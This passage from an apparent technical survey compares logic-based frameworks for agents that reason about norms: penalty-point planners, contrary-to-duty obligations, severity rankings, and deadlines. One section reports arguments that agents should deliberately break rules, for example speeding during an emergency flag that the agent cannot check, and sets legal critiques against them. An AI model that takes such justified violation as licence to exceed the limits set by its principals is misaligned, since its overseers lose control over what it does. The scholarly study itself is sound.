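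Every action also has a duration. The controller adds either the fact `emergency` or the fact `non_emergency` to the program. In an emergency, the planner minimises the total time first and uses the points only to break ties. Otherwise it minimises the points first. A third option is to set a time limit and look for the plan with the fewest points among those that meet it.

Some rules should hold even in an emergency. Tummala and Inclezan assign a much higher penalty, for example 50 points, to breaking the rules about pedestrians and school buses, and add a constraint that rejects any plan that incurs such a penalty. Where harm is unavoidable, as in the trolley problem, the constraint would leave the agent without a plan. The designer can then replace the constraint with an instruction to minimise such penalties before anything else.

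### A shortcut with numbers

In the main traffic example, a car has to get from location 6 to location 10. The short route passes a "do not enter" sign. On the long route, the car has to stop for a school bus. A drive along one road takes 5 time units above 55 miles per hour, 10 units from 36 to 55, and 15 units at 35 or less, whatever the length of the road. Stopping takes 2 units. Tummala and Inclezan give the first and third plans in this table, and the other two follow from their rules:

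| Plan | Speeds in miles per hour | Time units | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| long route | 15, 65, 15, stop, 25, 15 | 67 | 0 |
| short route within the speed limits | 15, 45, 15, 25 | 55 | 3 |
| short route, speeding | 45, 85, 45, 85 | 30 | 15 |
| short route, speeding more | 65, 85, 65, 85 | 20 | 15 |

In the third plan, the car incurs 3 points for the sign and 3 for speeding on each of the four roads. Outside an emergency, the car takes the long route, because it incurs no points there. According to the article, an emergency agent would choose the third plan. This can't be right under the printed rules, because the fourth plan is faster and incurs the same number of points. The penalty for speeding stops rising at 20 miles per hour over the limit, so an agent already that far over can go faster without incurring more points.

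The second plan applies when the car must arrive within 60 time units. The long route is then too slow, but the car can pass the sign at legal speeds and incur a penalty of only 3 points.

Neither of the two standard modes weighs time against points. In an emergency, the agent would accept any number of points to save a single time unit, provided it breaks none of the protected rules. When there is no emergency, it would accept any delay to avoid a single point. A designer who wanted a compromise could convert points into time. If a point counted as five time units, the long route would have the best total of the four plans, 67, and the short route within the speed limits would come second with 70. At two units per point, the fastest plan would be best with 50, and the long route would be worst. The choice of plan would therefore depend heavily on the conversion rate, which no traffic law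 specifies.

### Run times and comparisons

The second test domain for most of these systems is a building with locked and one-way doors, where some rooms may be on fire or contaminated. Its rules include a limit of three badge uses and a default duty to stay out of burning rooms, with an exception for agents in protective equipment.

| System | Domain | Scenarios | Average run times |
|---|---|---|---|
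| Inclezan and colleagues | traffic | 11 | 2–30 s |
| | rooms | 14, results printed for 5 | 2.4–3.3 s |
| Glaze and Inclezan | mine | 10, results printed for 2 | 0.1–2.7 s |
| | rooms | 14 | 7–10 s, or 13–16 s with one change of mode |
| Tummala and Inclezan | rooms | 14 | 0.2–0.4 s |
| | traffic | 13 | 3.6–19 s, later 2.6–6 s |

The groups of tests ran on different computers, so only comparisons within a row or on the same machine are very informative. Glaze and Inclezan's times roughly double when the mode changes because the solver has to run again.

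Tummala and Inclezan ran Harders and Inclezan's older framework on the same computer as their own penalty framework. In the rooms, the older framework took 2.3 to 3.4 seconds, and they suspect that its percentages slow it down. In traffic, the older framework was faster, at 0.6 to 1.8 seconds, because it does little to find a good speed for each road. The penalty framework's running time depends heavily on the number of possible speeds. In the first traffic scenario, going from six speeds to eight raised the time from about 4 seconds to 10. The later times in the table come from a version that skips rules about actions the agent can't physically perform at that moment.

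The penalty framework's emergency plans were longer than the older framework's Risky plans in six of the thirteen traffic scenarios, because the car stopped for people. In one such scenario, pedestrians are crossing at the next junction. The car drives on without stopping under the Risky plan. It stops under the emergency plan, but approaches the junction at 85 miles per hour on a road with a limit of 25. The constraint that protects people covers only the rules the designer has marked, which don't include the speed limit.

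Tummala and Inclezan also report that their non-emergency car drives close to the speed limit rather than very slowly, because the planner chooses the shorter of two plans with equal points. The durations printed in their paper can't produce this behavior on slow roads, where driving at 5 miles per hour takes the same 15 units as driving at 25.

### Explaining a choice

A user may want to know why an agent chose one plan over another. Merhout and Inclezan answer questions of the form "Why did the agent do X?" and "Why did it not do X?" by making the agent do the opposite. Their approach follows a social science finding that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened *rather than* something else.

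The test domain is a hospital where the agent assigns shifts to nurses under twenty policies. Understaffing a shift costs 5 points plus one for each missing nurse. Splitting a nurse's two weekly days off costs 3, and so does ignoring a nurse's preference. Suppose a user asks why a nurse called Zelda has Saturday, 3 February 2024, off. The program turns the question into a constraint that rules out what happened:

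`← assigned(zelda, 34, weekly_day_off)`

The number 34 is the day of the year. The solver then finds the best schedule that satisfies this constraint, and the program reads off the penalties, here 3 points under the rule that Zelda's first day off should be a Saturday. Each rule has English text attached, so the program can answer that any other schedule would have broken this rule. Similarly, if someone asked the car in the traffic example why it didn't take the short route, the answer would be the "do not enter" sign.

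In the second example, a user asks why Howard, who has no preferences, did not get the day shift on 8 February. Forcing him into that shift affects everyone else, and the solver can't find the best schedule in a reasonable time. The program stops it after five seconds and uses the best schedule so far, in which Yanni has to work a night although she prefers days. The explanation states that *all* possible schedules with Howard on the day shift would violate policies, and notes that other schedules may violate different ones. The unfinished search doesn't prove that every such schedule violates a policy, because there may be one without violations that the solver had not yet found.

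Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to twelve people. Nine said each explanation made sense at first reading. Five wanted more information about Howard's case, and three about Zelda's. The survey tested whether people understood the explanations, so it couldn't show whether the one about Howard was true.

The method also needs the original plan's penalties as a baseline. The original hospital schedule has none, so every penalty in the second schedule comes from the change. If the original plan already broke some rules, the program would have to subtract the penalties for those violations to find the ones that explain the choice.

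### Whether agents should break rules on purpose

Jones, Wray and Laird argue that deployed agents will inevitably face situations in which no course of action satisfies all their rules, laws, norms and goals. An agent that treats every rule as absolute then has no acceptable plan. Captain Novak, for example, is ordered to command a mission that the rules forbid him to command. Points at least let the agent choose the lesser violation. Tummala and Inclezan's other main argument is that following every traffic rule during a rescue operation could lead to a death.

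Another aim is to help policymakers by simulating people, who often break rules when the penalty is small. This use doesn't require a real agent that breaks rules. In the traffic example, the simulated driver goes at 85 because the penalty is no higher than at 65, which shows policymakers a flaw in the scale of penalties.

Some lawyers support the opposite view. O'Keefe et al. (2025) argue in the *Fordham Law Review* that AI agents should be designed to follow the law. They argue that agents won't do so by default, that aligning agents with the law is more legitimate than aligning them with values, and that law-following agents would help prevent abuses of government power. Each argument counts against the penalty framework. Its penalty points express the designer's view of how much each law matters, and whoever controls the agent can demote nearly all the rules by adding the single fact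 `emergency`, which the program cannot check.

The points also differ from real penalties, such as a speeding fine, because they only affect the ranking of the agent's plans. In the first proposal, Tummala considered disabling an agent that exceeds a maximum total, but the full version has no such limit.

A policy's author can write many justified violations as exceptions instead. If ambulances may pass red lights, the author can express this with a default and a preference, and the agent then complies with the policy when it passes one. This keeps the decision with the author and allows the exception to be checked for ambiguity and conflict. The agent needs to violate the policy deliberately only in cases that the author didn't foresee or couldn't resolve. The points are least reliable in unforeseen cases, because whoever set them didn't have those cases in mind. The framework's absolute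 bar on breaking the most important rules therefore matters more than its scale from one to three.

### What the designer has to supply

Tummala and Inclezan use the three-point scale only as an illustration and leave the real values to experts in ethics and traffic regulation. Because the planner adds points up, these experts have to decide not only how the rules rank in importance but also, for example, whether three one-point violations are as bad as one three-point violation. Even a high penalty doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow a rule. Without the constraint, an agent outside an emergency would drive past a stopped school bus, a 50-point violation, rather than commit seventeen 3-point violations, which total 51 points.

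Every prohibition and obligation needs a penalty. Tummala asked in 2023 whether there should be a default value, but the rules of the full version don't include one. If the designer forgets to set a penalty for a rule, the agent can break that rule without consequence, and the violation doesn't appear in the output.

The totals also depend on how the designer divides the world into steps. The planner applies the speeding penalty once per road, so modelling one long road as two short ones doubles both the penalty and the driving time. The designer should set durations as carefully as penalty points, because durations determine which plan the planner chooses in an emergency.

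The planner guarantees the best plan only if the policy is consistent and unambiguous. Inclezan and colleagues also assume that every action has a single possible outcome and that the agent knows the complete initial state. Neither assumption holds for a real car. If the car doesn't see the pedestrians, the rule about stopping for them never applies, and its plan incurs no penalty.

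## Handling duties after a violation, deadlines and history

A driver who damages a parked car must leave a name and address. Philosophers call this a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, because it arises only when the driver has already broken another duty. Contracts and laws contain many such obligations, such as the duty to pay interest on a late payment. They are difficult for any system with only two labels, because all the remaining options may be unacceptable, and the system then can't mark the one that fulfills the obligation as better than the others.

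### The gentle murder

The standard example, due to Forrester, consists of three sentences:

1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If he does murder him, he ought to be gentle about it.
3. Smith murders Jones.

Claßen and Delgrande, in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, suggest a harmless equivalent: a household robot should leave an antique vase alone, but if it has to move the vase, it should do so gently.

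In Standard Deontic Logic (SDL), the best-known logic of obligation, the three sentences lead to a contradiction. The second and third together imply that Smith ought to murder Jones gently. Murdering gently entails murdering, and in SDL every logical consequence of an obligation is also obligatory. So Smith ought to murder Jones, which contradicts the first sentence.

Permission laws don't produce this contradiction:

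`not-permitted murder`
`oblig gentle if murder`

The first law colours red every transition in which Smith murders Jones. The second does the same for transitions in which he murders Jones without being gentle, but those are already red. Deleting the second law would leave the graph unchanged, so an agent that consults the colours can't use them to work out how to limit the harm.

Sergot concedes that (C+)++ shares SDL's well-known weakness here, but says it can handle cases where time separates the breach from the duty that follows. In those cases the second duty concerns a later transition, whose colour the first breach does not determine, whereas the murder and its gentleness belong to the same transition.

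### The debtor's choice

With the debtor who owes £20,000 and has £10,000 in cash, the breach comes first. Kulicki and colleagues model the choice between buying a car and paying off half the debt with three states:

| State | Overdue debt | Cash | Car | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| now | £20,000 | £10,000 | no | red |
| after buying the car | £20,000 | none | yes | red |
| after paying half | £10,000 | none | no | red |

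A norm against overdue debts therefore doesn't favour paying. The other rules don't favour it either, because the green-green-green constraint and the recovery rule leave both transitions green, and Meyer's rule makes both red.

The conditional obligation to pay, which applies whenever the debtor has an overdue debt and some cash, does favour it. In the modal language, with X standing for either amount of debt, it is:

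□(overdue_debt(X) ∧ ¬cash(0) → Fₜ ¬pays_debt)

A ban on buying the car follows from this norm, although the norm doesn't mention cars.

This works because conditional norms on transitions allow *factual detachment*, in which a duty applies now if its condition is true now. Norms on states allow only *deontic detachment*, in which one duty follows from another duty instead of from the facts. Suppose people ought to help their neighbours, and ought to call ahead if they help. By deontic detachment, they ought to call ahead, which is bad advice for somebody who isn't going to help.

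A drawback of the conditional norm is that whoever writes it has to anticipate the breach. There are also still only two colours, so if the debtor could pay £5,000 and spend the rest, both that payment and the larger one would be green under the law. Kulicki and colleagues say in plain English that the debtor should pay as much as possible, but their formula requires only a payment. The two requirements are equivalent only when there is a single amount the debtor can pay.

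### Ranking breaches by severity

Ranking states instead of colouring them allows finer distinctions. In 2006 Sergot and Craven proposed ordering states by how well they comply with a list of norms. The order depends on how the norms are divided. Kulicki and colleagues write the ban on debts as two norms, one against owing £20,000 and one against owing £10,000. Each of the three states breaks exactly one norm, so counting broken norms produces a tie. If one norm instead forbids any overdue debt and the other forbids an overdue debt above £10,000, the state after paying half breaks one norm and the other two states break both. Paying then leads to the better state.

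Counting also treats all norms as equally important. In *Severity-Sensitive Robustness Analysis in Normative Systems*, Gasparini, Norman and colleagues let the author specify that breaking one norm is more severe than breaking another. They reject numerical penalties. If a robbery typically leads to six months in prison and a murder to 25 years, adding up the sentences would make 50 robberies as bad as a murder. Their severity order is partial, so two norms can be incomparable.

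By their definition, a state w is better than a state v if two conditions hold:

- w complies with some norm N that v breaks;
- every norm that w breaks and v complies with is less severe than N.

Their example is a sea-guard team that consists of a drone, a helicopter and a patrol boat, with five norms:

1. The drone must monitor a restricted area.
2. If the drone doesn't, the helicopter must.
3. If an unauthorised vessel is in the area, one of the three must intercept it.
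4. If nobody intercepts it, one of them must report it to headquarters.
5. The drone must not reveal its location.

The drone can't monitor and intercept at the same time, and it reveals its location by intercepting. Suppose a vessel enters the area while the helicopter and the boat are out of action. If the drone keeps monitoring and reports the vessel, it breaks only norm 3. If it intercepts the vessel, the team breaks norms 1, 2 and 5. Without a severity order, neither outcome is better. If norm 3 is more severe than each of norms 1, 2 and 5, interception is better, even though it breaks more norms.

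The software then gives rank 1 to every state that has no other state preferable to it, and ranks each remaining state one place below the worst of the states preferable to it. A model checker can use the ranks to test, for instance, whether the team can always intercept or report a vessel without ever breaking a norm of a given severity. The ranking also handles the gentle murder, because not murdering breaks no norm, a gentle murder breaks one, and a brutal murder breaks that norm and another.

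The method needs a set of norms without conflicts, and its algorithm compares states in pairs. For the 62,500 states of the corrected conference example, that would mean almost four billion ordered pairs. The test also limits how bad each state may be but not how often the agents commit violations, so a run with a minor breach in every state passes just as a run with only one does.

### Ranks that come from the rules

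Claßen and Delgrande compute ranks from the rules themselves. They work in the situation calculus, a logic that identifies each situation with the sequence of actions leading to it, and in GOLOG, a programming language for building complex actions out of simple ones. A rule δ ⇒ γ means that if the agent is committed to doing δ, it ought to do γ. Actions can have aspects such as "gently", so a gentle murder counts as a kind of murder. In words, the rules for Smith are:

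- any action ⇒ don't murder Jones
- murder Jones ⇒ murder Jones gently

One first tests each rule to see whether Smith could meet its condition while obeying the whole set. He can't murder Jones while obeying both rules, so the second rule is *exceptional*. The exceptional rules form a smaller set, to which one applies the same test. Smith can murder Jones and still obey the second rule on its own, so nothing is exceptional any more and the last set is empty. An action's rank is the position of the first set that it fully obeys, counting from zero:

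| Action | First set obeyed | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| anything but murder | both rules | 0 |
| gentle murder | the second rule | 1 |
| murder that isn't gentle | the empty set | 2 |

An obligation under a condition then consists of exactly the best ways of meeting that condition. If Smith murders Jones, he ought to do it gently, but it does not follow that he ought to murder Jones. The definition also blocks another odd inference of SDL, from "you ought to mail the letter" to "you ought to mail it or burn it".

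To use the ranks in planning, Claßen and Delgrande add a numeric fluent that starts at zero and grows by the rank of each action. An ordinary planner can then look for the plan with the lowest total. Unlike the penalty points in AOPL planners, these numbers don't have to be set by a designer. But Claßen and Delgrande guarantee the translation only for rules that don't test fluents, so the guarantee doesn't cover the debtor's rule about cash.

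The ranks also don't measure how serious a breach is. If one adds a ban on littering, littering gets rank 1, the same as a gentle murder, because a litterer still obeys the rule about murdering gently. Since the planner adds ranks up, two gentle murders count as being as bad as one brutal murder. The objection about the 50 robberies also applies here.

Exceptions cause another problem. In one example, people ought not to eat with their hands, but ought to eat pizza with their hands. The method gives rank 1 to eating pizza with one's hands, so the planner avoids pizza altogether. Claßen and Delgrande attribute this to the theory of default rules they adopted, which was meant for reasoning about what is normal. The pizza rule is an innocent exception, while the gentle murder rule limits the damage of a wrong, but both have the same form, so the notation does not distinguish them.

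### Contrary-to-duty rules in answer set programming

Answer set solvers accept *weak constraints*, which an answer set may violate at a cost. Each has a weight and a level. The solver minimises the total weight at the highest level first, and lower levels only break ties. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) uses them for obligations that can give way to others. One could write Smith's two duties like this, where `1@2` means weight 1 at level 2:

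`:~ murder. [1@2]`
`:~ murder, not gentle. [1@1]`

If the murder is a fact, every answer set violates the first constraint, and the second makes the solver prefer answer sets in which the murder is gentle. Levels also solve the problem of the 50 robberies, because if murder is on a higher level than robbery, no number of robberies can outweigh a murder. But whoever writes the norms has to place each one on some level, whereas Gasparini and colleagues can leave two norms incomparable.

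In another approach, *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) derives an obligation only if it is consistent with the facts. Without any assumptions, one ought not to kill. Once the killing is assumed, the ban no longer yields an obligation, and the duty to kill gently remains. This removes the contradiction, but a program that looks for violations would have to compare the killing with what was obligatory before the killing became a fact.

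Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre made a more fundamental change in 2023 with Deontic Equilibrium Logic, which adds operators for obligation and permission to the logic behind answer set programming. According to Merhout and Inclezan, these operators have their own precise meaning, and formulas containing them can be compiled into ordinary answer set programs.

### Counting invalid bids

Sergot's auction that tolerates three invalid bids from a player but not a fourth needs a counter for each player, because laws in C+ and (C+)++ can refer only to the present step. For a player X, with α standing for any opening bid or raise, the laws could be:

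`inertial invalid(X)`
`X signals α causes invalid(X)=n+1 if invalid(X)=n ∧ ¬pow(X,α)`, for n = 0, 1 and 2
`not-permitted X signals α if invalid(X)=3 ∧ ¬pow(X,α)`

The counter stops at 3 because the permission law treats all counts of 3 or more the same. Every query must also set the counters to zero at the start; otherwise the solver can return a run in which a player's first invalid bid is red.

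Each counter has four values, so three players multiply the number of states by 4³ = 64, and ten players multiply it by more than a million. With three players and bids of up to 100, the two fluents that make it possible to revoke a bid multiply the number of states by another 404, because the previous bidder has four possible values (including "none") and the previous bid has 101. Together with the counters, they turn each state into 25,856. Sergot also complains that such fluents make a description obscure.

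The extra work depends on the tool. A model checker that lists states individually has to handle all of them. In the formula for a satisfiability solver, each counter adds only four true-or-false constants per point in time, or 132 for three players and a run of ten steps. The formula therefore doesn't grow exponentially, though the search may still become harder.

### Laws that reach further back

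*Distant Causation in C+* (Craven and Sergot, 2005) introduces C+timed, a language whose laws, unlike those of C+, can connect states more than one step apart. In C+timed, one action can also determine another at the next step. Like C+, it translates into causal theories, and it can also express prohibitions and permissions.

Such laws suit norms with a fixed distance in time, for example a ban on bidding for two steps after an invalid bid. They are less suited to counting, because the four invalid bids can happen at any time. Without a counter, each choice of four steps needs its own causal rule, and a run of 20 steps has 4,845 such choices for every player.

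Another drawback is that what can happen next may depend on how the system got to its current state, not just on the state itself. An ordinary transition system can't represent this, so Craven and Sergot define a new structure, the *run system*. It also becomes harder to prove that something never happens. In the train and wet floor examples, a query about one step was enough to prove this for runs of any length, but that doesn't work if a step's colour depends on earlier steps. Sergot describes the extension as only a partial solution.

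### Deadlines

Transitions in C+ have no duration, and Sergot calls the encoding of delays and deadlines "awkward at best". Suppose a library lends books for 21 days. One of the two obvious ways to encode this is to make each step a day and give each book a fluent that counts the days left. Each fluent has 23 values (0 to 21, and one for a book that isn't on loan), so ten books have about 41 trillion combinations.

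The alternative is to treat the due date as an event:

`inertial owes(b)`
`borrow(b) causes owes(b)`
`return(b) causes ¬owes(b)`
`not-permitted due(b) ∧ ¬return(b) if owes(b)`

Ten books now add only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The contract net protocol handled its deadlines similarly, treating timeouts as events. Events are enough to check what follows if a deadline passes, but a planner needs the clock to work out which book to take back first, because without it a due date can arrive at any step.

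The step in which the due date passes is red, but no law then requires the late borrower to return the book. Such a duty would be another contrary-to-duty obligation, and the remedy from the debtor example works here too. One adds a fluent `overdue(b)`, which becomes true when the due date passes without a return, and the law `oblig return(b) if overdue(b)`, which makes every further day of delay red.

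Claßen and Delgrande, in *Towards a Temporal Account of Contrary-to-Duty Constraints over Complex Actions*, add deadlines of the form "within k steps" to their GOLOG rules. Their example is a puzzle by Roderick Chisholm:

- You ought to help your neighbour.
- If you help, you should tell them.
- If you don't help, you shouldn't tell them.
- You don't help.

These statements are consistent and independent of each other, but every encoding of them in SDL either is inconsistent or makes one follow from the others. In the 1990s Meyer and colleagues gave each norm its own violation constant. In their encoding, the duty to help applied to the next action, so a person who first told the neighbour and then helped still violated it. The designer also had to rank the combinations of violations by hand, and each added norm doubles the number of combinations.

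Claßen and Delgrande replace "next" with a choice between helping now, doing one other thing and then helping, and so on up to k steps. The resulting ranks are 0 for telling the neighbour and then helping in time, 1 for not telling, and 2 for telling and then failing to help. The printed condition for rank 0 allows one step too many. When the software translates the rules for an ordinary planner, it adds fluents that record whether the agent told the neighbour in the last few steps. The state therefore includes the history again, but nobody has to write it by hand.

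As printed, the rules apply again at every step, and each step in which the agent doesn't tell the neighbour adds at least one point. In longer plans, an agent that helps once and goes home therefore collects more points than one that tells and helps the neighbour over and over. To avoid this, the duty needs a condition such as "if the neighbour still needs help", which requires a fluent.

Claßen and Delgrande acknowledge that counting steps is also a crude measure of time. They suggest using clock time, or adopting Jan Broersen's idea that any condition can serve as a deadline. For instance, the neighbour's roof might have to be ready before it starts to rain.

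### Norms about whole runs

Kulicki and colleagues observe that colouring whole runs would be more precise than colouring single transitions, but they don't develop the idea. Temporal logic can already express norms about runs. In linear temporal logic, F means "now or at some later point" and X means "at the next step". If `inv` is true whenever a given player makes an invalid bid, the rule against a fourth one is:

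¬F(inv ∧ X F(inv ∧ X F(inv ∧ X F inv)))

The action description needs no counter for this. To check the formula, however, a model checker typically converts it into an automaton that counts the invalid bids, and combines the automaton with the graph. The number of states grows much as before, but only for checks that involve this norm. The check evaluates a run, but an agent about to bid still has to know how many of its three invalid bids it has used.

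Solda, Cabalar and colleagues' extension of answer set programming also covers norms about time. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) cites an earlier temporal deontic action logic by Giordano, Martelli and Dupré for verifying compliance with norms using an answer set solver.

Some norms can't be expressed by colouring steps, however many fluents one adds. Suppose the library only requires borrowers to return a book eventually. However long a borrower has kept the book, they could still return it tomorrow, so no step breaks the rule and there is no transition to colour red. Only an infinite run in which the book is never returned violates it. With a due date, the breach happens at a definite step, and a permission law can mark it.
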